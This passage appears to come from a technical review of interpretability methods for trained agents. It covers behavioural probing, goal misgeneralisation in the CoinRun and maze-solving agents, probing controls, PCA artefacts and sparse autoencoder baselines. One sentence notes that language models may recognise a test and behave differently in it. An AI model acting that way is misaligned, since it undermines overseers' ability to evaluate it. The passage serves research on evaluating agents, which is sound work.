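To find out why, Mi and colleagues freeze a moment of the simulation and place a virtual prey in it. They calculate what the prey would observe from its location, feed this observation to the trained policy and record how sharply the prey would turn. Repeating this across the area produces a map. The real agents can't see the virtual one, so the probing doesn't change their behaviour. To make these maps, the researchers must be able to query the policy with observations of their choice, but they don't need its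 activations.

The maps changed abruptly along the boundaries of a Voronoi diagram, the lines where the two nearest predators are equally far away. The turning response changed with position at a rate of about 40 near the boundaries and less than 5 elsewhere. Real prey also gathered near the boundaries, settling about 0.05 simulation units from the nearest one, compared with about 0.10 for three hand-written swarm models. When the predators moved, the prey fell behind the shifting boundary but returned to it after the predators stopped.

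Mi and colleagues conclude that prey have learned to use the boundary as a target. The evidence also fits the simpler rule of turning away from the nearest predator. A prey following this rule moves away from one predator until another becomes the nearest, which happens exactly at a boundary. The abrupt change in the maps is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each prey's observation lists the predators from nearest to farthest, and crossing a boundary swaps the first two entries. This sudden change in input could abruptly change the policy's output even if the policy has learned nothing about boundaries.

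The researchers could help decide between the two explanations with another environment experiment, in which they move the second-nearest predator but keep it second-nearest. This shifts the boundary, so prey that aim for the boundary should turn differently, whereas prey that only flee the nearest predator should not.

Some of the study's other maps show the critic's estimates instead of the policy's actions, so they are not purely behavioural. Such estimates can differ from what an agent does, as they did for the CoinRun agent.

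Experiments like these can show that an agent's behaviour depends on a feature of its surroundings, how strongly it depends on it, and whether the agent relies on its own memory. But as with the moved ball in simulated football, they can't identify the computation inside the network.

### Situations nobody thought to test

Experiments that change the environment, like any other recorded runs, cover only the situations researchers tried. Moving the coin seems an obvious test only after someone suggests that the agent may not be pursuing the coin. In a realistic environment, thousands of features could have coincided with the reward during training, and researchers can't test every combination of them. Language models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

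Researchers can automate part of the search for distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used training methods that favour levels with high "regret", the gap between the reward an agent earns and the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin has moved, so these methods train it on more of those levels. A method that only replays levels already seen in training can't find a distinguishing level if none ever appears. But a version that edits levels, and could therefore move the cheese away from its usual corner, prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the original training levels never separated the two goals.

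An analyst could use a similar search to test a finished agent. The search depends on which edits the program can make, a reward that is correct even in unusual levels, and a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the most complex of the three environments, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when that estimate had to come from the agent's own past results.

In theory, an agent's behaviour across enough situations can reveal a great deal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An observer can recover this model from the agent's policies under those changes. But the proof applies to agents that keep doing well when their environment changes, and researchers are often most interested in agents that fail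 to adapt, such as the one that runs past the coin.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even a complete record would not determine an agent's goal. They were writing about inferring human preferences, but the argument is general. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. Define an opposite planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

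$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

An agent that likes coins and plans well acts the same in every possible situation as one that hates coins and always plans badly. We can't choose between these explanations by preferring the simpler one, because they are about equally complex.

To choose between the two descriptions, an observer has to assume something about the agent's rationality that its behaviour can't confirm. This matters much less for predicting the agent than for knowing what it "really" wants, because both descriptions predict the same actions. Activations wouldn't automatically settle the question, since researchers would still have to decide which activity counts as the agent's reward.

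A prediction contest would be more decisive for a given agent. One team could run any environment experiments it liked, and another could do the same and also study the activations. Both teams would then predict what the agent does in new situations, chosen because the remaining explanations imply different behaviour there. If both teams did equally well, the activations would have added nothing to the behavioural explanation, at least for predicting that agent. With the CoinRun agent, activations would have proved useful if someone had used them to predict that it would run past the coin before anyone had thought of moving the coin.

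## Can activation patterns alone show how an agent decides?

To test whether internal activity can reveal a computation, researchers need a system whose workings they already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose the MOS 6502, a processor from the era of the Apple I and the Atari games console. They used a simulation that tracks 3,510 of its transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours". They then analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience.

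Engineering students can learn the correct explanation of how the processor works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes its stored values or communicates with the rest of the machine. To add two numbers, it sends them to an arithmetic unit made of one-bit adders. Each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

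| Method | What it returned | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | Transistors that only one game needs | They do simple jobs, such as addition, that have nothing to do with a specific game |
| Relating each transistor's switching to pixel brightness | Strong "tuning" in a few transistors | None of the five examples shown relates directly to the brightness of the next pixel |
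| Correlating transistors with one another | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination across 64 transistors | Recordings from brains look much the same, so the pattern says little about the computation |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past predicts another's future | Some real influences between regions | It also reported a false influence and missed a real one |
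| Reducing all activity to six dimensions | Dimensions that follow the clock and the read-write signal | It doesn't show how the processor handles information |

The lesion experiment can mislead even though it is causal and so might seem the most convincing. Disabling a transistor stopped all three games in 1,560 cases, two games in 200 and one game in 186, and made no difference in 1,565. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

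Part of the problem was how they measured behaviour. They recorded only whether a game got far enough to draw its first picture, so a broken adder and a broken memory register could look identical. They write that lesions would have been far more meaningful if they had also controlled exactly which code the processor was running. That would have improved the behavioural half of the experiment, because they already had complete data on the processor's activity.

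Merel and colleagues, who built the virtual rodent, reply that the supposed failure of these methods is "partly a misdirection". Neuroscientists developed the methods to study sensation and action in real brains, and often based them on assumptions about the kinds of processing they expected to find there. A processor that carries out one instruction after another fits these assumptions poorly, and a network that controls a body fits them better. Jonas and Kording had anticipated this objection. They accept that brains and processors differ greatly but see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

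The two studies disagree less than this exchange suggests, because both recovered broad facts about a system from its activity and neither recovered an algorithm. In the virtual rodent, the methods found a broad division between a module that predicts reward and one that produces movement. In the microprocessor, they found, for example, that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds intermediate results. The virtual rodent is therefore good evidence that the methods can find large functional parts of a network, but weak evidence that they can show how the network decides.

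### Information the network doesn't use

The tuned transistors seemed to follow brightness but didn't directly control it. Similarly, a decoder can find information that a network never uses. Researchers can check whether a decoder has memorised its training data by measuring its selectivity, which is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019) call the task with random labels a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

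The real task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels, using the internal representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. For example, "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. Grammatical knowledge does not help with this task, so a decoder has to identify each word and memorise its label.

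| Decoder | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three decoders look equally good on the real task. The control task shows that the larger neural network can learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear decoders were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but less selective, 26.0 against 31.4.

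A control task for an agent has to account for time, because a decoder for the forager's hunger could succeed by reading a step counter. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its decoders predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning will work when patched in, and states from early in the chain work more often. One of the controls therefore shuffles labels only among states from the same position in the chain. All 50 decoders in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect decoder scores 1. The equivalent control for the forager would shuffle hunger labels among different runs at the same time step.

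*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels and guess the most common one for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a decoder that scored 74.48% on the control labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective decoder in the study, although the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective. A high control score may therefore come from a representation that makes each word easy to identify, rather than from a powerful decoder.

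*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A decoder that memorises thousands of arbitrary labels needs a long description, so it scores badly even if its accuracy is high. According to the paper, this measure needs less tuning of the decoder than selectivity does.

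Both measures help separate what the activations contain from what the decoder learned by itself, but neither shows that the network uses the information. An untrained forager's activations would also reveal whether food is in view, because they depend on what the agent sees. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention, which has its own problems.

### Patterns created by dimensionality reduction

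Plots of activations in two dimensions often show smooth curves or loops, which can look like the trace of an orderly computation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that pure noise can produce them too. They consider a random walk, in which each new position is the previous one plus a random step. If the walk is long and has many more dimensions than steps, principal component $k$ accounts for a share of the variance equal to

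$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The $k$th component's share of the variance is $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$, where the factor $6/\pi^2$ makes the shares add up to 1. The first component gets 61% and the second 15%, so a two-dimensional plot shows about 76% of the variance, which the paper rounds to about 80%. If two components account for three-quarters of the variance in a short recording, they may therefore reflect only slow drift.

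The shape of the plot is also predictable. In a walk of $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ at step $t$ is roughly proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched the predicted curves.

They studied how a network's weights change during training, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of this kind. How well it applies to a forager's hidden state depends on the length of the recording, because it assumes many more dimensions than steps. With 512 units, that assumption holds for 50 steps but not for 10,000.

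A hidden state also can't drift forever if the network gradually forgets. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein model this as a walk that loses a fraction $\alpha$ of its distance from the origin at each step. It behaves like a free random walk until it approaches a distance of

$$r_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}$$

in units of the typical step length. If the forager's memory fades by 1% per step, $r_c$ is about 7.1. A free walk covers a distance of about $\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ steps, so it would get that far in roughly 50 steps. In much longer recordings, the variance is spread over more components and the artefact is weaker.

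Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, describe a related artefact that Shinn demonstrated the same year. If every run contains one smooth burst of activity that comes slightly earlier in some runs than in others, PCA returns components that oscillate, although nothing in the recordings does. Dyer and Kording add that jPCA, a method that looks for rotating patterns, can find rotations that don't exist.

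Merel and colleagues applied jPCA to the virtual rodent's network and found rotations in both modules, slower in the core than in the policy layers. The fastest rotation in the policy layers matched the pace of the rat's running. Because the movement was measured independently, this match makes it unlikely that the rotation is an artifact of jPCA. But the rat's legs move in cycles and the network receives the joint angles as input, so the network's activity would probably rotate even if the rotation did nothing to produce the running.

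The same study reports that units became active one after another between the rat's two taps on the orb. The plot sorts 128 units by the time of their highest activity, but sorting pure noise this way also gives a neat diagonal. Merel and colleagues' better argument is that the sequences repeated reliably each time the rat performed the behaviour. A simple check is to sort the units using half of the trials and plot the other half.

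The usual safeguard against these artefacts is to repeat the whole analysis on artificial data that are equally smooth but contain no structure of interest. For the forager, a researcher could simulate random walks with the same step sizes and rate of forgetting. If the real plot looks no different from the simulated ones, it adds no evidence. This safeguard covers only the artefacts that the researcher thought to simulate, and a match doesn't prove that the activations are meaningless, because a real sequence of stages could also trace a parabola.

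### Similarity scores that disagree

Measures of similarity can give different results for the same two networks because each leaves out different information. The forager with units A and B at four moments shows how much the results can differ. Its centred kernel alignment (CKA) with a network that had only unit A was 0.71.

If we now compare it with a network that has both units, but with A's values ten times as large, the CKA is again 0.71. Linear regression predicts every unit in one network perfectly from the units in the other, and the two networks behave identically if the connections leading out of A are ten times weaker. The same CKA can therefore occur when half of the information is missing or when none is.

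The opposite error is also possible. Suppose both networks contain the enlarged unit A. The first also has B, and the second has a unit C, unrelated to A or B, whose values are 1, −1, −1 and 1.

| Networks | CKA | Variance in the second network's units that the first predicts, averaged over units |
|---|---|---|
| A and B; A only | 0.71 | 100% |
| A and B; enlarged A and B | 0.71 | 100% |
| Enlarged A and B; enlarged A and C | 0.9999 | 50% |

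CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so it stays high even though B and C have nothing in common. If the forager's decision to turn back depended on B in one network and on C in the other, a CKA of almost 1 would hide the only difference relevant to that decision. Regression can also miss differences. It gives 100% in the first row because the network with two units can predict the network with one, but the average in the other direction is only 50%.

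Reporting several measures makes such cases visible, and comparing each score with the scores of untrained networks shows what counts as high. But researchers still have to decide which differences should count, and they can't do this from the activations alone. One behavioural criterion is that a useful measure should give lower scores to pairs of agents that act differently in the situations under study. This criterion is limited because two agents can act alike for different reasons.

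### Plausible features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders produce features that people can often label, and researchers commonly judge an autoencoder by the quality of these labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether good labels require a network that has learned anything.

They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers, and with copies saved before training began. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but fed the model fresh noise for every word, so even a repeated word gave it a different input each time.

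For each of 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder, another language model read text that activated the feature and wrote an explanation of it. It then used this explanation to tell passages with correctly marked words from passages with incorrectly marked ones. For the largest model, scores on this task overlapped between trained and random networks, while the noise control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also often similar for trained and random networks.

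Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may be responsible. Most words and topics appear rarely, and a random network may largely preserve this pattern, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a specific word even if the network has learned nothing. They did find a difference in complexity, which they measured as the entropy of each feature's activity across words. This entropy is low if the feature responds to only a few words. It increased in deeper layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random ones.

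It isn't clear how far this result applies to game-playing agents. Random copies of smaller Pythia models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that the scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues argue that useful chess concepts don't have to be rare the way words are. The toy forager could be more like language here, because food is in view at only a few steps. A feature for "food to the left" could therefore appear in an untrained forager.

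The recommended safeguard is to train the same autoencoder on a randomised copy of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests whether these methods beat random baselines. A randomised copy shows which average scores even a random network can achieve, but not whether a specific feature matters to the trained agent. A "food to the left" feature may be present before training and become useful only later, when the network learns to turn left in response. Testing whether the feature matters requires changing it in the trained agent and observing where the agent goes.

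### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a group of units, with their connections, that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for a behaviour. More than one circuit can fit the same behaviour. Suppose an agent turns left at a junction if exactly one of two lamps is on. Its network has four relevant units, P, Q, R and S, each of which takes the value 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The agent turns left if P − Q + R + S is greater than 0.5.

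| Lamps on | P: at least one | Q: both | R: only the first | S: only the second | P − Q + R + S | Turns left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

One researcher could report that the agent uses P and Q to check whether any lamp is on and then rule out the case where both are. Another could report that it uses R and S to check for two separate patterns. The agent still behaves perfectly if the first researcher silences R and S, or if the second silences P and Q, so either circuit alone is enough to produce the behaviour and neither is necessary.

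Silencing one unit at a time is even more misleading. Only silencing Q causes a mistake, because P then makes the agent turn left when both lamps are on. A researcher would conclude that Q is essential, although silencing P and Q together causes no mistakes. The microprocessor study also disabled one transistor at a time, so it couldn't detect such combinations.

Researchers can guard against this by silencing groups of units as well as single ones and reporting every circuit that passes, not just the first. This is easy with four units, which have only 16 subsets, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs alone, and testing all larger groups is impossible. Researchers can narrow the search by asking which of the remaining circuits would behave differently when the network is damaged or the input is ambiguous. For example, P, Q, R and S may not all respond alike if a lamp is half lit. Circuits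 that agree in every test may be equally good for predicting the agent, but only a more detailed record of the network could show how much each contributes.

### States the network never enters

Interventions are the standard way to address most of these problems, but they can put a network into a state it never normally enters, as with the pinned queen in chess. Even a simple ablation can do this. In the decoder example, unit A was always −1 or 1 at the training moments, so replacing it with its average sets it to 0, a value it never had.

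The combination of values can be abnormal even if each value is ordinary. A common way to measure this is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

where $h$ is the edited state, $\mu$ the average state and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how the units vary together. Take two units with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The state (1, 1) is at a distance of 1.0, which is unremarkable. If a researcher copies in a value of −1 for the second unit from another run, the state becomes (1, −1), at a distance of 6.3. Both values came from real runs, but the network has probably never seen them together.

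This could help explain the mixed results when Merel and colleagues wrote recorded activity into the virtual rodent's network. They had recorded the activity while the rodent was in one posture, but the network received it together with sensory inputs from a different posture.

Researchers can reject edits above a set distance and use random control edits at the same distance as the real edit. The distance formula works best if normal states form a single oval cloud. If they form two separate clusters, a point halfway between them can have a distance of 0 even though that state never occurs.

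A more basic difficulty is that separating two explanations sometimes requires an unusual state. If the forager's hunger always rises with the time since it left a patch, any edit that changes one without the other creates a combination that has never occurred in the network. Keeping the edit within the normal range would leave the two explanations as hard to separate as they are in the behavioural data. The solution is to change the environment first, for example by feeding the agent on its way, so that the network reaches the unusual combination without an edit.

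The researcher can then combine the two kinds of experiment. In an invented example, the forager returns to the old patch in 60% of normal runs and in 25% of runs where it has just eaten. The researcher repeats the runs where it has just eaten, but sets the hunger signal to its value from a matching normal run. If the return rate rises to 55%, restoring the signal has recovered 30 of the 35 percentage points lost after feeding. This would be strong evidence that feeding affects the agent's choice mainly through that signal. A return rate of 26% would be strong evidence against that hypothesis, even if a decoder can read hunger accurately from the network.

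Several recent critics of interpretability research want hypotheses that can fail in this way. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 that calls for higher scientific standards, including falsifiable and reproducible claims, and propose a common framework for evaluating such claims. For the forager, this means stating the expected return rates before the experiment and repeating the experiment on separately trained agents. The hunger signal may lie along a different direction in each agent, so the researcher has to find it again every time.

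## A maze agent that pursued two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed both the choices and the activations of an agent that had learned an unintended goal. The agent was one of 15 maze-solving networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained for their work on goal misgeneralisation, which also produced the CoinRun agent. As far as Mini and colleagues knew, nobody had previously located the representation of a goal inside a trained policy network.

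The agent is a cartoon mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze. Reaching the cheese earns it 10 points and ends the run. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block at the top right. Walking to the corner brought the mouse close to the cheese but not necessarily onto it, so it was useful to learn both to head for the corner and to look for cheese. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes walked past the turning that led to it and continued towards the top right.

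The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. It receives an image of the entire maze at every step and has no memory.

### Predicting the mouse's choice

The mouse has to choose at the "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the training block. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

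They tried 11 measurements of the maze as predictors. Six beat this baseline on their own, and the main analysis used three:

- corner distance, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- path distance, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- visual distance, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

A logistic regression on these three features correctly predicted 82.4% of outcomes in held-out mazes. All three coefficients were negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner or far from the decision square. Its choice therefore depends on the maze and isn't just a random switch between two habits.

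The regression was still wrong in about 18% of mazes. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the mouse picks its actions at random from the network's probabilities. The regression also predicts whether the mouse reached the cheese, not which way it turned at the decision square. A longer path gives the mouse more chances to take a wrong step at random, which could make path distance look important even if it had no effect on the turn.

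### Separating the distances

Cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line. Path distance and visual distance are correlated at 0.886, which gives them variance inflation factors of 4.64 and 4.66. The standard errors of their coefficients are therefore about 2.2 times as large as they would be without the correlation. Corner distance, with a factor of 1.05, is hardly affected.

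Visual distance matters most for theory. If an agent values the cheese less the longer it takes to reach, it should consider only the number of steps. If it also responds to cheese that looks close but lies behind a wall, its choices depend partly on appearance. The researchers had privately predicted this effect from "shard theory", the idea that a trained agent has several drives, each strongest in situations like those where training rewarded it.

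Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) first reported their work in a blog post with the same title as the paper. In the post, they used four features and reached 83.3% accuracy, against a baseline of 69.1% in that sample. The fourth feature was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the training block. Its coefficient was positive, so the mouse seemed more likely to go for the cheese when the block was farther away. But when they used this feature alone, its coefficient was negative. This result confused them, and a reader warned that correlated features can make even the sign of a coefficient misleading.

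Grietzer and Turner (2023) responded with a second post, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*. They fitted thousands of regressions on different data splits and feature sets, looking for features whose coefficients kept the same sign as when each feature was used alone. The fourth feature failed this test, and they dropped it as a statistical artefact. They also measured how much accuracy fell when they removed features.

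| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Corner distance | 77.3% |
| Path and visual distance | 75.9% |
| Corner and visual distance | 81.9% |
| Corner and path distance | 81.7% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All three, plus steps from the cheese to the corner | 84.1% |

Corner distance is the most useful of the three. Adding visual distance to the other two gains only 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes.

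The test of signs is questionable. Multiple regression estimates each feature's effect with the other features held constant, so a sign can reverse for a good reason. Another reader of the first post suggested that a distant corner may attract the mouse less, as distant cheese does, which would explain the fourth feature's positive coefficient without any artefact. The test also excluded the number of steps from the cheese to the corner, which improves accuracy more than either path or visual distance does.

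Grietzer and Turner call their procedure "non-rigorous" and report that a statistics consultant knew of no easy rigorous method for their situation. They relied partly on editing mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese. This test gives better evidence than the regression that path distance matters, because it measures the turn itself. Edits that changed only visual distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

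The evidence for visual distance is weak in other ways too. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to 13 networks, including this one, whose training blocks ranged from 3×3 to 15×15 squares. The coefficients for corner distance and path distance were negative in all 13, but the coefficient for visual distance was zero in three and positive in one. Turner later regretted making visual distance a main result of the first post, yet the main text of the later paper still concludes that visual closeness to the cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it.

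### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The internal analysis focused on a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 32,768 activations, divided into 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze.

The researchers first compared the network's activations on the same maze with and without cheese to find where it represents the cheese. Grietzer then looked through the affected channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese and had no other visible effect. The team also moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose activations followed it.

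They then used activation patching to test whether these channels affect behaviour through the cheese's position. They replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this replacement should not change the action when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed 11% of the time when the positions matched and 40% when they differed. The higher rate for different positions shows that the cheese's position matters, while the changes when the positions matched suggest that the channels also carry something else.

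The 40% is hard to interpret on its own. Even a perfect set of cheese channels would score below 100%, because moving the cheese doesn't always change which way the mouse should turn. In addition, the rest of the network still receives an image with the cheese in its original position.

A second test included a control. The researchers measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over all free squares in 30 mazes.

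| Replaced channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But replacing these channels changed behaviour by 0.88% even when the cheese hadn't moved, more than replacing the random channels did in either condition. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this effect is weaker than their hypothesis predicted. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on actions, and that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

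### Moving the target

If the channels carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, editing them should send the mouse somewhere else. The researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for targets towards the top right and often failed elsewhere.

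To measure its success, they removed the cheese from the mazes and targeted each square in turn. The score for a square $t$ steps from the start is

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct action at step $i$ of the direct path. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, so long and short paths can be compared. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 alone and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value in each.

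These scores are higher than the rate at which the mouse follows a whole path without a mistake. Suppose the mouse goes the right way with probability 0.9 at each of three corridor squares and 0.1 at one junction. It takes this path only 7% of the time, but the score is 0.52. On a ten-step path, the mouse would make no mistakes 1.3% of the time if every step had a probability of 0.647, and 2.6% of the time if every step had a probability of 0.695.

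Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms for pursuing cheese that they didn't find. This is plausible, because silencing channel 55 had only a slight effect. But setting one large value in a grid only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces, which may also explain part of the difference.

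The team also edited the whole layer at once. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with cheese, with the mouse at its starting position. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector throughout a run made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Random changes of similar size made its movements incoherent, so the vector's effect wasn't just general damage. Adding a similar "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. But adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse pursue cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it head for the corner less.

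### What the combination explains

The regression describes when the mouse goes for the cheese but doesn't show how to redirect the mouse. The channel experiments show one way the cheese's position influences the mouse's actions, but not why the mouse often ignores cheese that the network has located.

In the paper's examples, when the replaced activations placed the cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went there. When they placed it far from the corner, the mouse usually ignored it and headed for the top right. This matches the effect of corner distance in the regression, even though the image in front of the mouse had not changed. Editing channel 55 with the same strength everywhere also had less effect for squares further from the path to the corner. Some of the mouse's neglect of distant cheese therefore probably arises after this layer, rather than from a failure to detect the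 cheese. Neither the regression nor a map of the channels would have been enough to infer this.

The researchers could have tested this idea more directly by editing the cheese's position in only the 11 channels, across thousands of mazes, and fitting a regression with both the real and edited positions. The coefficients would show how much of the corner-distance effect depends on these channels. The behavioural statistics and the activation analysis agree in selected examples, but the researchers did not quantify the link between them.

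*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a follow-up, looked for the source of the neglect closer to the output. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 was much more active when the path to the cheese led up. When the cheese was in the training block and the channel was highly active, going up was almost always correct. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the high-activity cases, but up was usually the wrong way to the cheese. The further the cheese was from the corner, the less often the channel's activity matched the correct direction, which again fits the regression.

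Setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's success rate at finding the cheese from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. This shows that the channel affects movement, but it's weaker evidence that the channel causes the misgeneralisation. The mouse starts at the bottom left and rarely needs to go up in these mazes, so weakening any tendency to go up could have helped it. A fairer test would also include mazes with cheese in the top-left corner.

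### A goal or a belief?

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader asked why they didn't see it as the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. A hungry person who is told that the bread is in another cupboard will walk to that cupboard, but their desire for bread hasn't changed.

One of the researchers replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target, and that changing the target's location changes part of that computation. Different cheese-tracking channels also seemed to make the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions, which wouldn't happen if they only recorded the cheese's position. The reader agreed that motivation must consist of simpler operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent with complicated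 plans. The researcher accepted this and said such control wasn't the main purpose of the work.

The experiments mostly support the belief interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. A vector that represented a desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is, and adding it should make the mouse seek cheese more strongly. But in a few mazes, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese led to different behaviour, so the vector doesn't only affect what the network detects.

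The choice of word makes little difference when predicting where this mouse goes. It matters for the claim that the researchers found the mouse's goals, because they showed much more about how the network represents the target than about what makes the mouse choose between the target and the corner.

### Would broader training remove the second goal?

Another objection is that the mouse's two goals may be a product of its unusually narrow training. A reader of the statistics post predicted that small changes to the training, such as sometimes placing cheese in the bottom-right corner as well, would produce a mouse that nearly always finds the cheese. The regression would then have little to explain. The reader also expected a more advanced learning algorithm to do better on the original training mazes.

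The researchers expected the behaviour to survive many slight changes. They pointed out that even the network with a 15×15 training block, which fills many of the smaller mazes, sometimes went to the corner. But they had found only a few such runs, which partly supports the objection. They also thought that scattering the cheese over 25 squares throughout the maze might produce a more consistent cheese-seeker. Later experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues also support the objection, because including a modest share of levels that separated the two goals was enough to prevent misgeneralisation in their agents.

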